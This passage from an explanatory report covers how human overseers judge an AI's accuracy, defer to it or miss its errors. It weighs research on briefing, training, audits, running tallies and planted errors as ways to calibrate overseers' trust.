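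Half of the participants also received research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answers. These didn't help overall, as participants got 73% right with them and 74% without. They would have done just as well by accepting everything the AI said. Experts reviewed the research questions for the AI's twelve wrong answers and considered only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

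Recchia and colleagues suspect that simple deference also explains part of an earlier result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that people had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove that people deferred.

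Such a strategy can look like good oversight. If someone knows 30 of 100 answers and accepts an AI's answers to the other 70, of which 60% are right, they get 72 right without catching any of the AI's errors on those 70. With a better AI that also gets the first 30 right, the person adds nothing to the score.

None of these experiments measured people's initial trust in the AI or how they updated it. Participants had a roughly accurate description of the AI, and the researchers tracked confidence in each answer rather than in the AI. But people who grow more confident in wrong answers may count those answers as successes, like the biased learners in Agnew and colleagues' study.

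### Do overseers overweight failures or discount them?

Many researchers think people judge machines too harshly when they fail. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites work on *algorithm aversion*, in which a few visible errors lowered trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify and led people to abandon algorithms that outperformed them. Most participants in Guo and Yang's drone experiment gave failures more weight than successes. The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues slightly supports this pattern, even after allowing for surprise, as do the learning rates for Li and Steyvers's overconfident AI. If overseers learn this way, those who have seen an AI fail should become too cautious. Their misses would then need another cause, such as an inflated starting belief or failures they never saw.

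The argument that overseers discount failures rests on a difference between these experiments and real work. In nearly all of the studies, researchers announced each error as soon as it happened, and nobody could dispute it, whereas an overseer at work has to notice that something went wrong and decide whose fault it was. Grigorev, for example, blamed his new laptop when his coding agent began to build a hundred things he didn't want. Even when errors were announced, Leong and Zaki's participants discounted those made by human advisers they thought well of. People in the multi-task experiment changed their reports less often when they had a high opinion of the AI, and Chung and Yang's largest group gave successes slightly more weight than failures.

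Much of the evidence for overweighting is weaker than it looks. A sharp drop in trust after a failure indicates bias only if it is larger than Bayesian updating would produce, and Guo and Yang's participants rated their trust rather than the AI's accuracy. After allowing for surprise, the remaining evidence is a small difference in how often people change their reports and a difference in learning rates that reverses when the AI is underconfident.

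The direct evidence for discounting is no better. The people with high opinions who rarely changed their reports may have held firm beliefs, and Recchia and colleagues' evaluators didn't know that the answers were wrong. Experiments with AI give stronger support for a third possibility, that many people barely change their reported belief after either a success or a failure. A tester who finds an overseer still overrating an AI after many failures should check for this before looking for a bias that favours successes.

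Overweighting and discounting can also occur in the same person. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its overseer recognises only one in four of its errors. She counts each of those double but mistakes the other errors for successes. After 100 outputs she has counted 95 successes and 5 failures, which she weights as 10. Leaving her starting belief aside, she expects an accuracy of 95/105, or about 90%. She would show a clear negativity bias in an experiment that announced every error, but at work she overrates the AI and expects about half as many errors as it makes.

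Approval records from real workplaces can't separate these explanations unless they include what the overseer learned about the outcomes. If someone approves more of an agent's actions in the sixth month than in the first, the agent may have improved, or the person may have changed for any of the reasons that could explain the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers. Distinguishing these possibilities requires records of whether each approved action turned out to be wrong, whether the overseer learned of it, and what accuracy they expected before and after.

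## Choosing and briefing overseers

When an overseer starts with too much trust but learns normally, briefing them is usually a better first step than choosing someone else, because a few true sentences can change a starting belief. Selection is more useful for finding people with skills and habits that a briefing can't teach, such as the ability to think of the refund test.

### What questionnaires predict

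Choosing people who are less inclined to trust machines lowers starting beliefs about the AI's accuracy only slightly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* links a one-point difference on its five-point trust scale to a difference of 7 or 8 percentage points in expected accuracy. Candidates seldom differ by a full point, and on a similar scale in Chung and Yang's experiment, people typically differed from their group's average by about half a point. Choosing someone half a point lower might reduce the starting belief from 95% to 91%, which is still far too high for an AI that is right 80% of the time.

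The link with behaviour is weaker still. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's propensity to trust did not predict whether they relied on an AI. The researchers expected trust measured just before a decision to be a better predictor, but an employer can measure that only after the person has started the job.

Chung and Yang used a questionnaire before the experiment to try to predict which of their three groups a person would fall into. The groups differed in seven of the 28 characteristics measured. The oscillators scored higher on belief in traditional gender roles, positive mood, extraversion and intellect (wide interests and imagination). The disbelievers were more neurotic, expected automation to be less useful, and scored lower on the "high expectations" part of the perfect automation schema.

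From these seven scores, the researchers built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, that put 70% of people in the right group. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone would have done just as well, because 91 of the 130 participants, also 70%, were in that group. The tree found 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators. The arithmetic suggests that these percentages refer to all 130 participants. If so, the tree misplaced 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, and most of the people it was tested on had also been used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new people.

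Even a perfect version wouldn't find the people this employer is worried about. It identifies people who trust very little and people whose trust swings, but it could easily classify someone who trusts an AI too much as a Bayesian decision maker.

### Knowledge and experience

AI literacy is a poor criterion too, since people with more of it can start out trusting AI more. People who know a little about AI may also rely on it the most. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

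Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand.

But changing an answer is sometimes right, because the advice may be correct. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes were correct at the lowest level of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have improved some people's judgement as well as making them more reluctant to change their answers. Very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

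*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a simpler pattern, in which people with higher AI literacy relied somewhat more on a conversational AI. An employer who sets a minimum score on an AI literacy questionnaire could therefore increase or reduce overseers' reliance on AI.

Expertise in the task itself also has mixed effects. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy various skin lesions, before and after seeing advice from an AI model. Dermatologists with more years of practice were less likely to change their answers. But the advice was right 83% of the time, compared with 68% for the dermatologists on their own, so ignoring it was often a mistake.

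### What sceptics cost

An employer can reduce missed errors by choosing people who expect the AI to fail, but these people will also reject more of its correct outputs. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and three overseers are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. In the usual model of such judgements, suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and the same curve, shifted up by two standard deviations, for wrong ones. Each overseer rejects any output they think is more likely to be wrong than right.

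| Errors the overseer expects | Misses | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83 | 1 | 84 |
| 10% (correct) | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| 30% | 28 | 70 | 98 |

The sceptic misses about half as many errors as the well-informed overseer but rejects more than four times as many correct outputs. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the sceptic is the best of the three. But the well-informed overseer could do better than the sceptic by taking that harm into account and rejecting any output with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong, which would give about 15 misses and 155 false alarms. Employers should therefore tell overseers how much harm a miss does rather than look for people whose mistaken belief happens to have a similar effect.

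Checking also takes time from other work. Chung and Yang's disbelievers looked at the drone photographs themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. While looking, they had to neglect a second task, keeping a moving circle on a target. They scored 133 points lower on that task (out of 1,000) and only 14 points higher on detecting threats (out of 500). The 14-point difference could be due to chance. The detection score also rewarded speed, so the disbelievers may have been more accurate but slower.

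A group can miss fewer of an AI's errors without being generally sceptical of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did on the aircraft task with the results of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but less convinced that it was more accurate than humans. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture showed enough to reveal the error, the cadets followed the advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the others.

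Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of all trials. This would mean that the cadets avoided misses without rejecting more correct advice, but the figures probably include people who had no reason to change their answer. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their count of 516 cadet trials nearly matches the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice. If all of those trials were counted, someone who was already right and whose answer the AI agreed with would be recorded as rejecting its advice. The cadets were also better at the task and took the survey three years later, so the difference in misses can't be attributed to their AI training alone.

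### Testing candidates with planted errors

A short behavioural test probably selects overseers better than a questionnaire, although none of these experiments compared the two directly. Merritt and colleagues found only a weak link between propensity to trust and monitoring. If an employer picks the less trusting of two random candidates, that person will report closer monitoring than the other only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

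Suppose two candidates each review 40 AI outputs, 20 of which contain a planted error. If one would catch 70% of such errors in the long run and the other 50%, the better candidate will catch more of the 20 about nine times in ten, counting a tie as half. With only five planted errors, this falls to about three times in four. Smaller differences are harder to detect. Even with 20 errors, a candidate who catches 70% in the long run will outscore one who catches 60% only about three times in four, again counting a tie as half.

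A test for choosing overseers has to resemble the job. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got none of five practice aircraft right later changed their answers after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. But in the comparison with cadets, the practice score didn't predict who followed wrong advice, and neither did attitudes to AI or experience with it. Having people identify aircraft on their own measures their skill, but it doesn't show what they will do when an AI gives the wrong answer.

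The test must also include correct outputs, or someone who rejects everything will get full marks. Candidates will be more alert and errors more common than at work, so the scores are better for comparing people than for predicting how many errors they will miss on the job.

Before the test, the employer should ask each candidate how many of the AI's next 100 ordinary outputs they expect to be wrong. A candidate who is good at finding errors but expects too few probably needs only a briefing, and rejecting them would lose the employer a good overseer.

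### What a briefing saves

Suppose an overseer expects 95% accuracy from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and her belief has a strength of 20. It is then equivalent to 19 successes and 1 failure, so after *n* typical outcomes she expects an accuracy of

(19 + 0.8*n*) / (20 + *n*).

This reaches 0.85 after 40 outcomes. If her belief has a strength of 100, equivalent to 95 successes and 5 failures, it takes 200. In general, the number of outcomes needed is

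strength × (starting belief − target) / (target − real accuracy).

Suppose a check costs her 12 and saves her 80 whenever the output is wrong. She will start checking when her belief falls to 0.85, meaning she expects 15% of outputs to be wrong. Until then she approves everything, so she misses 8 errors if the delay lasts 40 outputs, or 40 errors if it lasts 200. An employer who convinces her of the true figure on the first day prevents those misses. If she finds out what happened to only one approved output in ten, the delay grows to 400 or 2,000 outputs, with 80 or 400 errors.

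The employer could also show her a record of 200 past outputs, 160 of them correct. How much this helps depends on how strongly she holds her belief and how much weight she gives the record.

| | Strength of 20 | Strength of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes needed to reach 0.85 | 40 | 200 |
| Outcomes needed to reach 0.81 | 280 | 1,400 |
| Belief after the record, if she counts it in full | 0.81 | 0.85 |
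| Belief after the record, if she counts it at a quarter | 0.84 | 0.90 |

If she has a strong belief and half trusts the record, she may need to see a much longer one before she starts checking.

### Experiments that changed what people were told

An early experiment with a language model changed what people believed about its motives rather than its accuracy. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group used GPT-3, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

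According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people who heard the positive description believed it, as did 79% of those who heard the neutral one, but only 44% of those who heard the negative one. The positive group also rated the chatbots' advice higher, although all three groups used the same chatbots. The effects were larger with GPT-3.

Later work suggests that such descriptions change opinions more than reliance. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to attribute more mental abilities to the models. In a second study, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model that was wrong half the time. Every group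 agreed with the model on 74% to 77% of questions, including the group that saw no video.

The machine video made a difference only when the model contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They agreed with consistent answers about as often as everyone else, and half of those answers were wrong too. The video may have helped people act on visible faults, but it didn't make them more skeptical of answers that read well.

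Horowitz and Kahn instead told some participants that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. The more favorable description made people change their answers only about 2 percentage points more often, and people with below-average trust in AI mostly ignored it. The West Point cadets responded more strongly. Counting both AI and human advisers, they switched in 8.5% of cases after the favorable description and 4.6% after the other. Their civilian counterparts switched almost equally often after either description.

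Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, but the advice was equally likely to be right under both descriptions. The cadets reasonably took the briefing seriously, which also means that a false briefing would have misled them.

### General warnings and measured track records

Participants in the 2026 experiment who were warned that AI makes mistakes estimated nearly the same error rate as those who weren't, possibly because the warning didn't include a rate.

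A general warning can also make an overseer's expectations more accurate for one kind of task and less accurate for another. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time on web pages and 80% on database scripts, and an overseer expects 95% on both. If a warning lowers both expectations to 87%, she will expect 13 errors in every 100 web pages, when the agent averages 2. She will also expect 13 in every 100 scripts, when it averages 20. Showing her a separate track record for each kind of task would correct both expectations.

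Explaining why an AI fails can increase trust in it. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. An explanation may make errors seem like understandable exceptions, so a briefing that explains an AI's errors should also say how often they happen.

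A useful briefing might read: "We checked 200 database scripts from this version of the agent in November. Forty were wrong, and 12 of those would have deleted data." This specifies the version, the task and the error rate, whereas readers have to guess what accuracy the star ratings in Leong and Zaki's experiments stand for. The count of serious errors also helps the overseer decide which scripts to check most carefully.

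Correcting the belief should mainly affect whether people use the AI's output at all. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments with the general public, people were more likely to change their answers if they thought their kind of adviser, AI or human, was better suited to the task than the other kind. This opinion didn't affect how far they moved when they did change an answer. When the researchers described the same advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate, the opinion was no longer consistently linked to whether people used the advice. A stated accuracy figure may partly replace people's general opinion, but the evidence is weak.

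### When a briefing fails

Some overseers won't believe the briefing. Lucas and colleagues suggest that one reason is that workers tend to assume a machine's designers meant it to do good. The employer can find out who doubts the briefing by asking overseers again, right after it, how many of the next 100 outputs will be wrong. Each person's answer matters more than the average, and anyone who still expects too few errors may need to look through the marked outputs themselves.

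The effect of a briefing can also wear off. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who watched the companion video and then used the model's answers rated the cognitive abilities of language models at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people who only watched the video. The study measured this within a single session, so it provides little evidence about how long a briefing's effect lasts at work.

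Experience can also undo an accurate briefing if the overseer counts unnoticed errors as successes. Suppose a briefing correctly leads her to expect 80% accuracy, and she holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen 16 successes and 4 failures. If she then reviews 100 outputs and notices only 4 of the 20 errors, she will count 96 more successes and expect an accuracy of 112/120, or 93%. Repeating the briefing would help only until the errors she kept missing raised her estimate again.

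Finally, a briefing may lower trust in everything the AI does. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers in the chatbot experiment, suggested that telling people to be suspicious of something may just make them more suspicious in general. To check, the employer can ask overseers before and after the briefing to estimate the AI's accuracy on two tasks, one it does well and one it does badly. If their estimates were the same before the briefing, an effective briefing should make them differ. If both fall by the same amount, the briefing has only made overseers more suspicious overall, and they will probably start rejecting good work.

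## Training overseers and showing them outcomes

A briefing gives Anna the figure she lacked, but Ben started with the right figure and drifted away from it because he counted only every second failure. People like Ben need practice with failures, or a record of outcomes that they can't reweigh in their heads. Experiments support some of these remedies, but the experimenters trained or informed participants without first identifying those who gave failures too little weight.

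### Failures during training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for one group and caught all ten for the other. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

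When the aid first missed a fault in this period, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had met failures in training. At the next missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. Training of this kind mostly helps people learn that lesson earlier, which is worthwhile if the first real failure could erase a database.

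The training also helped only with the kind of error the students had practised on. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students accepted it, about equally many in each group. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but not watch more closely for missed alarms. The limitation seems to last, because when 45 people returned to another simulated control room a week after training, those who had practised with missed alarms were still very prone to accept wrong diagnoses. An overseer who has practised on dangerous deletions may therefore be no better at noticing code that ignores refunds, so the training should include every kind of error that matters.

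Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* tested the effect of a single failure in a larger experiment with a similar simulation. The 88 students who took part had learned to diagnose the faults by hand. In a short practice trial, the aid was always right. In the real session, it gave every student 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. For half of the students, it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one.

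The fuller account in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure. Checking stayed high throughout. Over about two hours, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Seeing the failure seems to have given students a habit of checking that continued after their trust recovered.

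The researchers take the slow recovery as a sign that failures affect trust more than successes do. Fair counting would look much the same. After one failure, someone who expected an accuracy of *m* needs

*m* / (1 − *m*) successes

to return to *m*, however strong the belief was. That is 4 successes for someone who expected 0.80 and 19 for someone who expected 0.95. The students rated their trust rather than the aid's accuracy, so the comparison is rough, but 20 successes don't require a negativity bias.

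Of the 11 students who accepted the aid's last wrong diagnosis, only one knew that the readings contradicted it. Six hadn't checked every necessary reading, and the other four had checked them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Training people to weigh failures better wouldn't have helped those four, but making them write down each reading before approving the diagnosis might have.

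These results partly conflict with an influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The students who experienced an early failure made far fewer errors, though they still made some, so training may be able to reduce the bias but not eliminate it. The review also found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, which is plausible because practice with an aid that keeps being right gives people no reason to check it.

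None of these experiments measured how much weight people gave to failures. The training may have corrected an inflated starting belief or created a habit without changing a bias like Ben's.

### Audits of what the overseer approved

Overseers can't learn from failures they never hear about, and showing them outcomes has the strongest evidence of any remedy here. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and then answered again. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the always-right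 assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw errors, so feedback worked mainly by lowering trust in bad assistants, though not always enough. In the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded 61% of people on the fifth question, after four wrong answers in a row. But the researchers had chosen a fifth question that each person was very unsure about. Someone whose initial trust was equivalent to having seen 19 right answers and 1 wrong one would, after four more errors, still expect the assistant to be right 79% of the time (19/24), and could reasonably prefer its answer to a guess. Five conversations are too few to distinguish such a person from a biased learner.

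At work, an audit can supply the missing outcomes. The employer picks a random sample of the outputs that the overseer approved, has someone reliable check them, and shows the overseer the results. The sample must be random because errors found without an audit are usually conspicuous. It must also be large enough that it probably contains an error. If 2% of approved outputs are wrong, a sample of 10 has only an 18% chance of containing an error, while a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. When the AI is very accurate, errors are so rare that several overseers may have to share one audit.

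### A running tally

Some overseers hardly change their stated belief when they see the outcomes. The obvious remedy for them is a display that counts the AI's right and wrong outputs. After 50 outputs, Ben believes that the AI is right 72% of the time, but a tally would show him 30 right and 20 wrong, or 60% right. The tally would also help a conservative overseer.

The closest test is *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), which gave 108 people 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. One group of 18 saw a chart of the AI's performance and their own over time. The chart significantly increased a measure of engagement. The paper's abstract also lists it among the aids that significantly improved performance, but the gain in accuracy was only borderline (*p* = 0.092). A group of 18 is too small to settle whether the chart improves accuracy, and the study did not test it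 on people whose beliefs had failed to change.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people used automation whose reliability changed and got immediate feedback on how well they did with its help. Their trust fell in both groups and didn't follow the changes in reliability, possibly because a correct final answer doesn't show whether the automation was right or the person corrected it. An overseer's tally should therefore record whether the AI's own output was right before any correction, and keep each kind of task separate.

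Once an AI has produced many outputs, a recent change in its performance barely affects its overall accuracy. Suppose an AI gets 990 of its first 1,000 outputs right and then only 40 of the next 50. Its overall accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.1%, a drop few people would notice. The display should show both overall accuracy and accuracy over the latest 50 outputs, which in this case would be 80%.

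### Predictions written down in advance

A tally won't persuade an overseer who thinks the failures in it don't count, and an overseer judging a failure afterwards can always find a reason to excuse the AI. Grigorev, for example, could blame his new laptop, which lacked the state file. But an agent that does damage when a file is missing will probably do so the next time one is missing.

The overseer can make this harder by writing down, before a batch of work, how many of the next 20 outputs she expects to be wrong and what will count as the AI's error. Suppose she predicts one error, a 5% rate, and 4 of the 20 outputs are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, 4 or more errors would occur in less than 2% of such batches. She can still argue that her estimate was right, but she has to attribute the errors to bad luck, and another batch will test that claim.

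An overseer should be free to record excuses for the AI's failures, provided that she reviews its successes in the same way. If she attributes 15 of 20 failures to unusual circumstances but only 2 of 80 successes to easy cases, her records will show that she discounts failures far more often than successes.

This remedy is an inference from how confirmation bias works. Asking overseers for predictions is evidently not enough by itself, because participants in the multi-task experiment did report what they expected after every outcome, and about two-thirds of their reports didn't change. Overseers probably have to compare their predictions with the results, over a batch large enough to make any difference clear.

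### Planted errors

When overseers overlook errors and count them as successes, the employer can plant known errors among the real work. Airports have done this for years. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes X-ray machines that insert realistic images of threats during routine baggage screening. A message then says whether the screener found the image or missed it by not responding in time. A message also appears when the screener raises an alarm although the machine inserted nothing.

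According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, many countries require such a system, partly because real threats are rare, and airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. This shows that planting errors is practical in serious work. It isn't evidence that planted errors correct people's beliefs about an AI, because the screeners were looking for weapons rather than judging a machine's accuracy.

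Planted errors also let the employer estimate how many real errors the overseer missed. Suppose she reviews 300 ordinary outputs mixed with 20 planted errors. She catches 12 of the 20, or 60%, and finds 9 real errors. If real and planted errors are equally hard to find, the ordinary outputs contained about 15 real errors (9/0.6), and she missed about 6. Based on the errors she found, she would estimate the AI's error rate at 3%, but it is about 5%. The employer can show her the corrected figure without checking all 300 outputs.

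The system has to reveal each planted error soon afterwards, to prevent harm and to keep the error out of the AI's record. Otherwise an overseer could see up to 35 errors in 320 outputs and conclude that the AI is wrong 11% of the time.

### Extra help when trust is high

A system can give people more help when they are most likely to rely on it too much, instead of changing how they learn. In *Adjust for Trust*, people answered 30 questions with advice from an AI. After each one, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

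The researchers then had the AI add reasons it might be wrong, but only after a person rated their trust above 8. People accepted wrong advice 10% to 23% less often at those moments. Showing the same reasons every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A forced pause of ten seconds at high trust also helped. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer so that people wouldn't reject good advice.

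In a version with a real language model and 30 people per group, adaptive help reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted from 56% to 42% when their trust was high. It reduced the share of correct answers they rejected from 65% to 44% when their trust was low.

The system needed people to rate their trust after every question. When the researchers tried to infer high trust from the history of answers and outcomes instead, their best method scored about 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of high-trust moments it found with the share of its detections that were correct. The rule also responds to high trust whether or not it is excessive, so an overseer who correctly trusts a very accurate AI would keep getting warnings. Since the help doesn't change the person's belief, its benefit may well end when the help stops.

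The content of a system's messages may matter as much as their timing. In 15 logged chatbot sessions with *CRiDiT*, the system's rules prescribed explanations for overtrust, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases observed. Six cases without a control group are only weak evidence, but they fit the older finding that explaining errors can raise trust.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

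| What the diagnosis found | Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer rarely learns of failures | Random audits of approvals | Jones and colleagues tested immediate feedback, but not delayed or partial audits |
| Reports barely move after any outcome | Running tally, overall and recent | Inferred; one small test of a similar chart was inconclusive |
| The overseer explains failures away | Predictions and rules for blame, written in advance | Inferred |
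| Failures count for less, whatever the overseer believes | Tally, with failures in training | Training reduced misses, but nobody measured the weight of failures |
| The overseer counts overlooked errors as successes | Planted errors with prompt feedback | Routine at airports; effect on beliefs about AI untested |
| High trust leads to hasty approval | Reasons for doubt, or a pause, at high trust | Tested, with a trust rating after every decision |

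An employer who can adopt only one remedy should probably start with audits. They are supported by the best evidence, and they provide the outcomes that a tally or a written prediction must be compared with to be useful.

### How these remedies can backfire

A vivid failure may destroy trust instead of correcting it. Lucas and colleagues write that machines can regain trust by performing better, though people's original blind faith doesn't return. Losing blind faith does no harm, but an overseer who rejects everything after one bad deletion is of little use. The employer can tell a collapse from a fair reaction by comparing the drop in trust with the Bayesian benchmark. For an overseer whose starting trust is equivalent to 19 successes and 1 failure, one more failure should lower the expected accuracy from 0.95 to about 0.90, so a fall to 0.50 is far too much.

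Trainers should also avoid bunching failures together for effect. Strickland and colleagues found two-speed learning, in which trust fell sharply after two errors in a row and recovered after a single success. A session full of failures might therefore make a strong impression but change little by the next day. Scattering failures among successes is also closer to the real work.

Planted errors carry the same risk as training with one kind of failure, because overseers may learn to recognise the planted kind. If all the planted errors come from one template, the catch rate may rise only because overseers have learned the template. The employer should keep changing the source of the planted errors, and compare their catch rate with the rate for real errors that audits uncover.

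An AI's good record becomes a less reliable guide when the developer replaces the AI with a new version. Suppose the old version got 380 of 400 outputs right and the new one is right only 80% of the time. After 50 outputs from the new version, 40 of them right, an overseer who counts the whole old record will expect 420/450, or 93%, of outputs to be right. If she gives the old record a tenth of the weight, counting it as 38 successes and 2 failures, she will expect 78/90, or 87%. The tally should restart at zero with each new version, with the old record visible only as background. The old planted errors may need replacing too, since the new version may make different kinds of errors.

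### When to test again

No experiment shows how long such training lasts in a real job. The ones above followed people for a few hours, or tested them a week later. A cautious schedule would be to repeat the 60-output test

1. within a week of the training,
2. after one month and after three months,
3. twice a year from then on.

When an overseer gets a new version of the AI or a new kind of task, a shorter check is enough. She probably weighs failures much as she did before, but her expectations of the AI may now be wrong. Before she starts, the employer should ask her how many of the next 100 outputs will be wrong and compare her answer with a freshly marked sample. This takes little of her time.

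Each full test needs new outputs, including some kinds of error that the training didn't cover. It also needs a comparison group. People an employer selects for low scores will tend to score higher the next time even without training, because some of them were just careless or unlucky the first time. If the employer trains a randomly chosen half first, the other half will show how much improvement to expect without training.

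Lower trust after training doesn't prove that the training worked. Suppose an overseer starts at 8 and 2 and counts failures at half weight. After the first 30 outputs of the 60-output test, she expects a success rate of 0.71, while a fair learner with the same start would expect 0.58. If the training only makes her more pessimistic, so that she starts at 5 and 5 but still counts failures at half weight, she will expect 0.62 after 30 outputs. That is closer to 0.58, but a fair learner who started at 5 and 5 would expect 0.50, and her failure weight, calculated from her new starting belief, is still 0.5.

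The training has worked if that weight rises from about 0.5 to about 1 at both points in the test, and rises clearly more than in the untrained half. The increase should last at least three months. Audits of her real work should show that she misses fewer errors, including kinds that weren't in her training, and rejects no more correct outputs than before.
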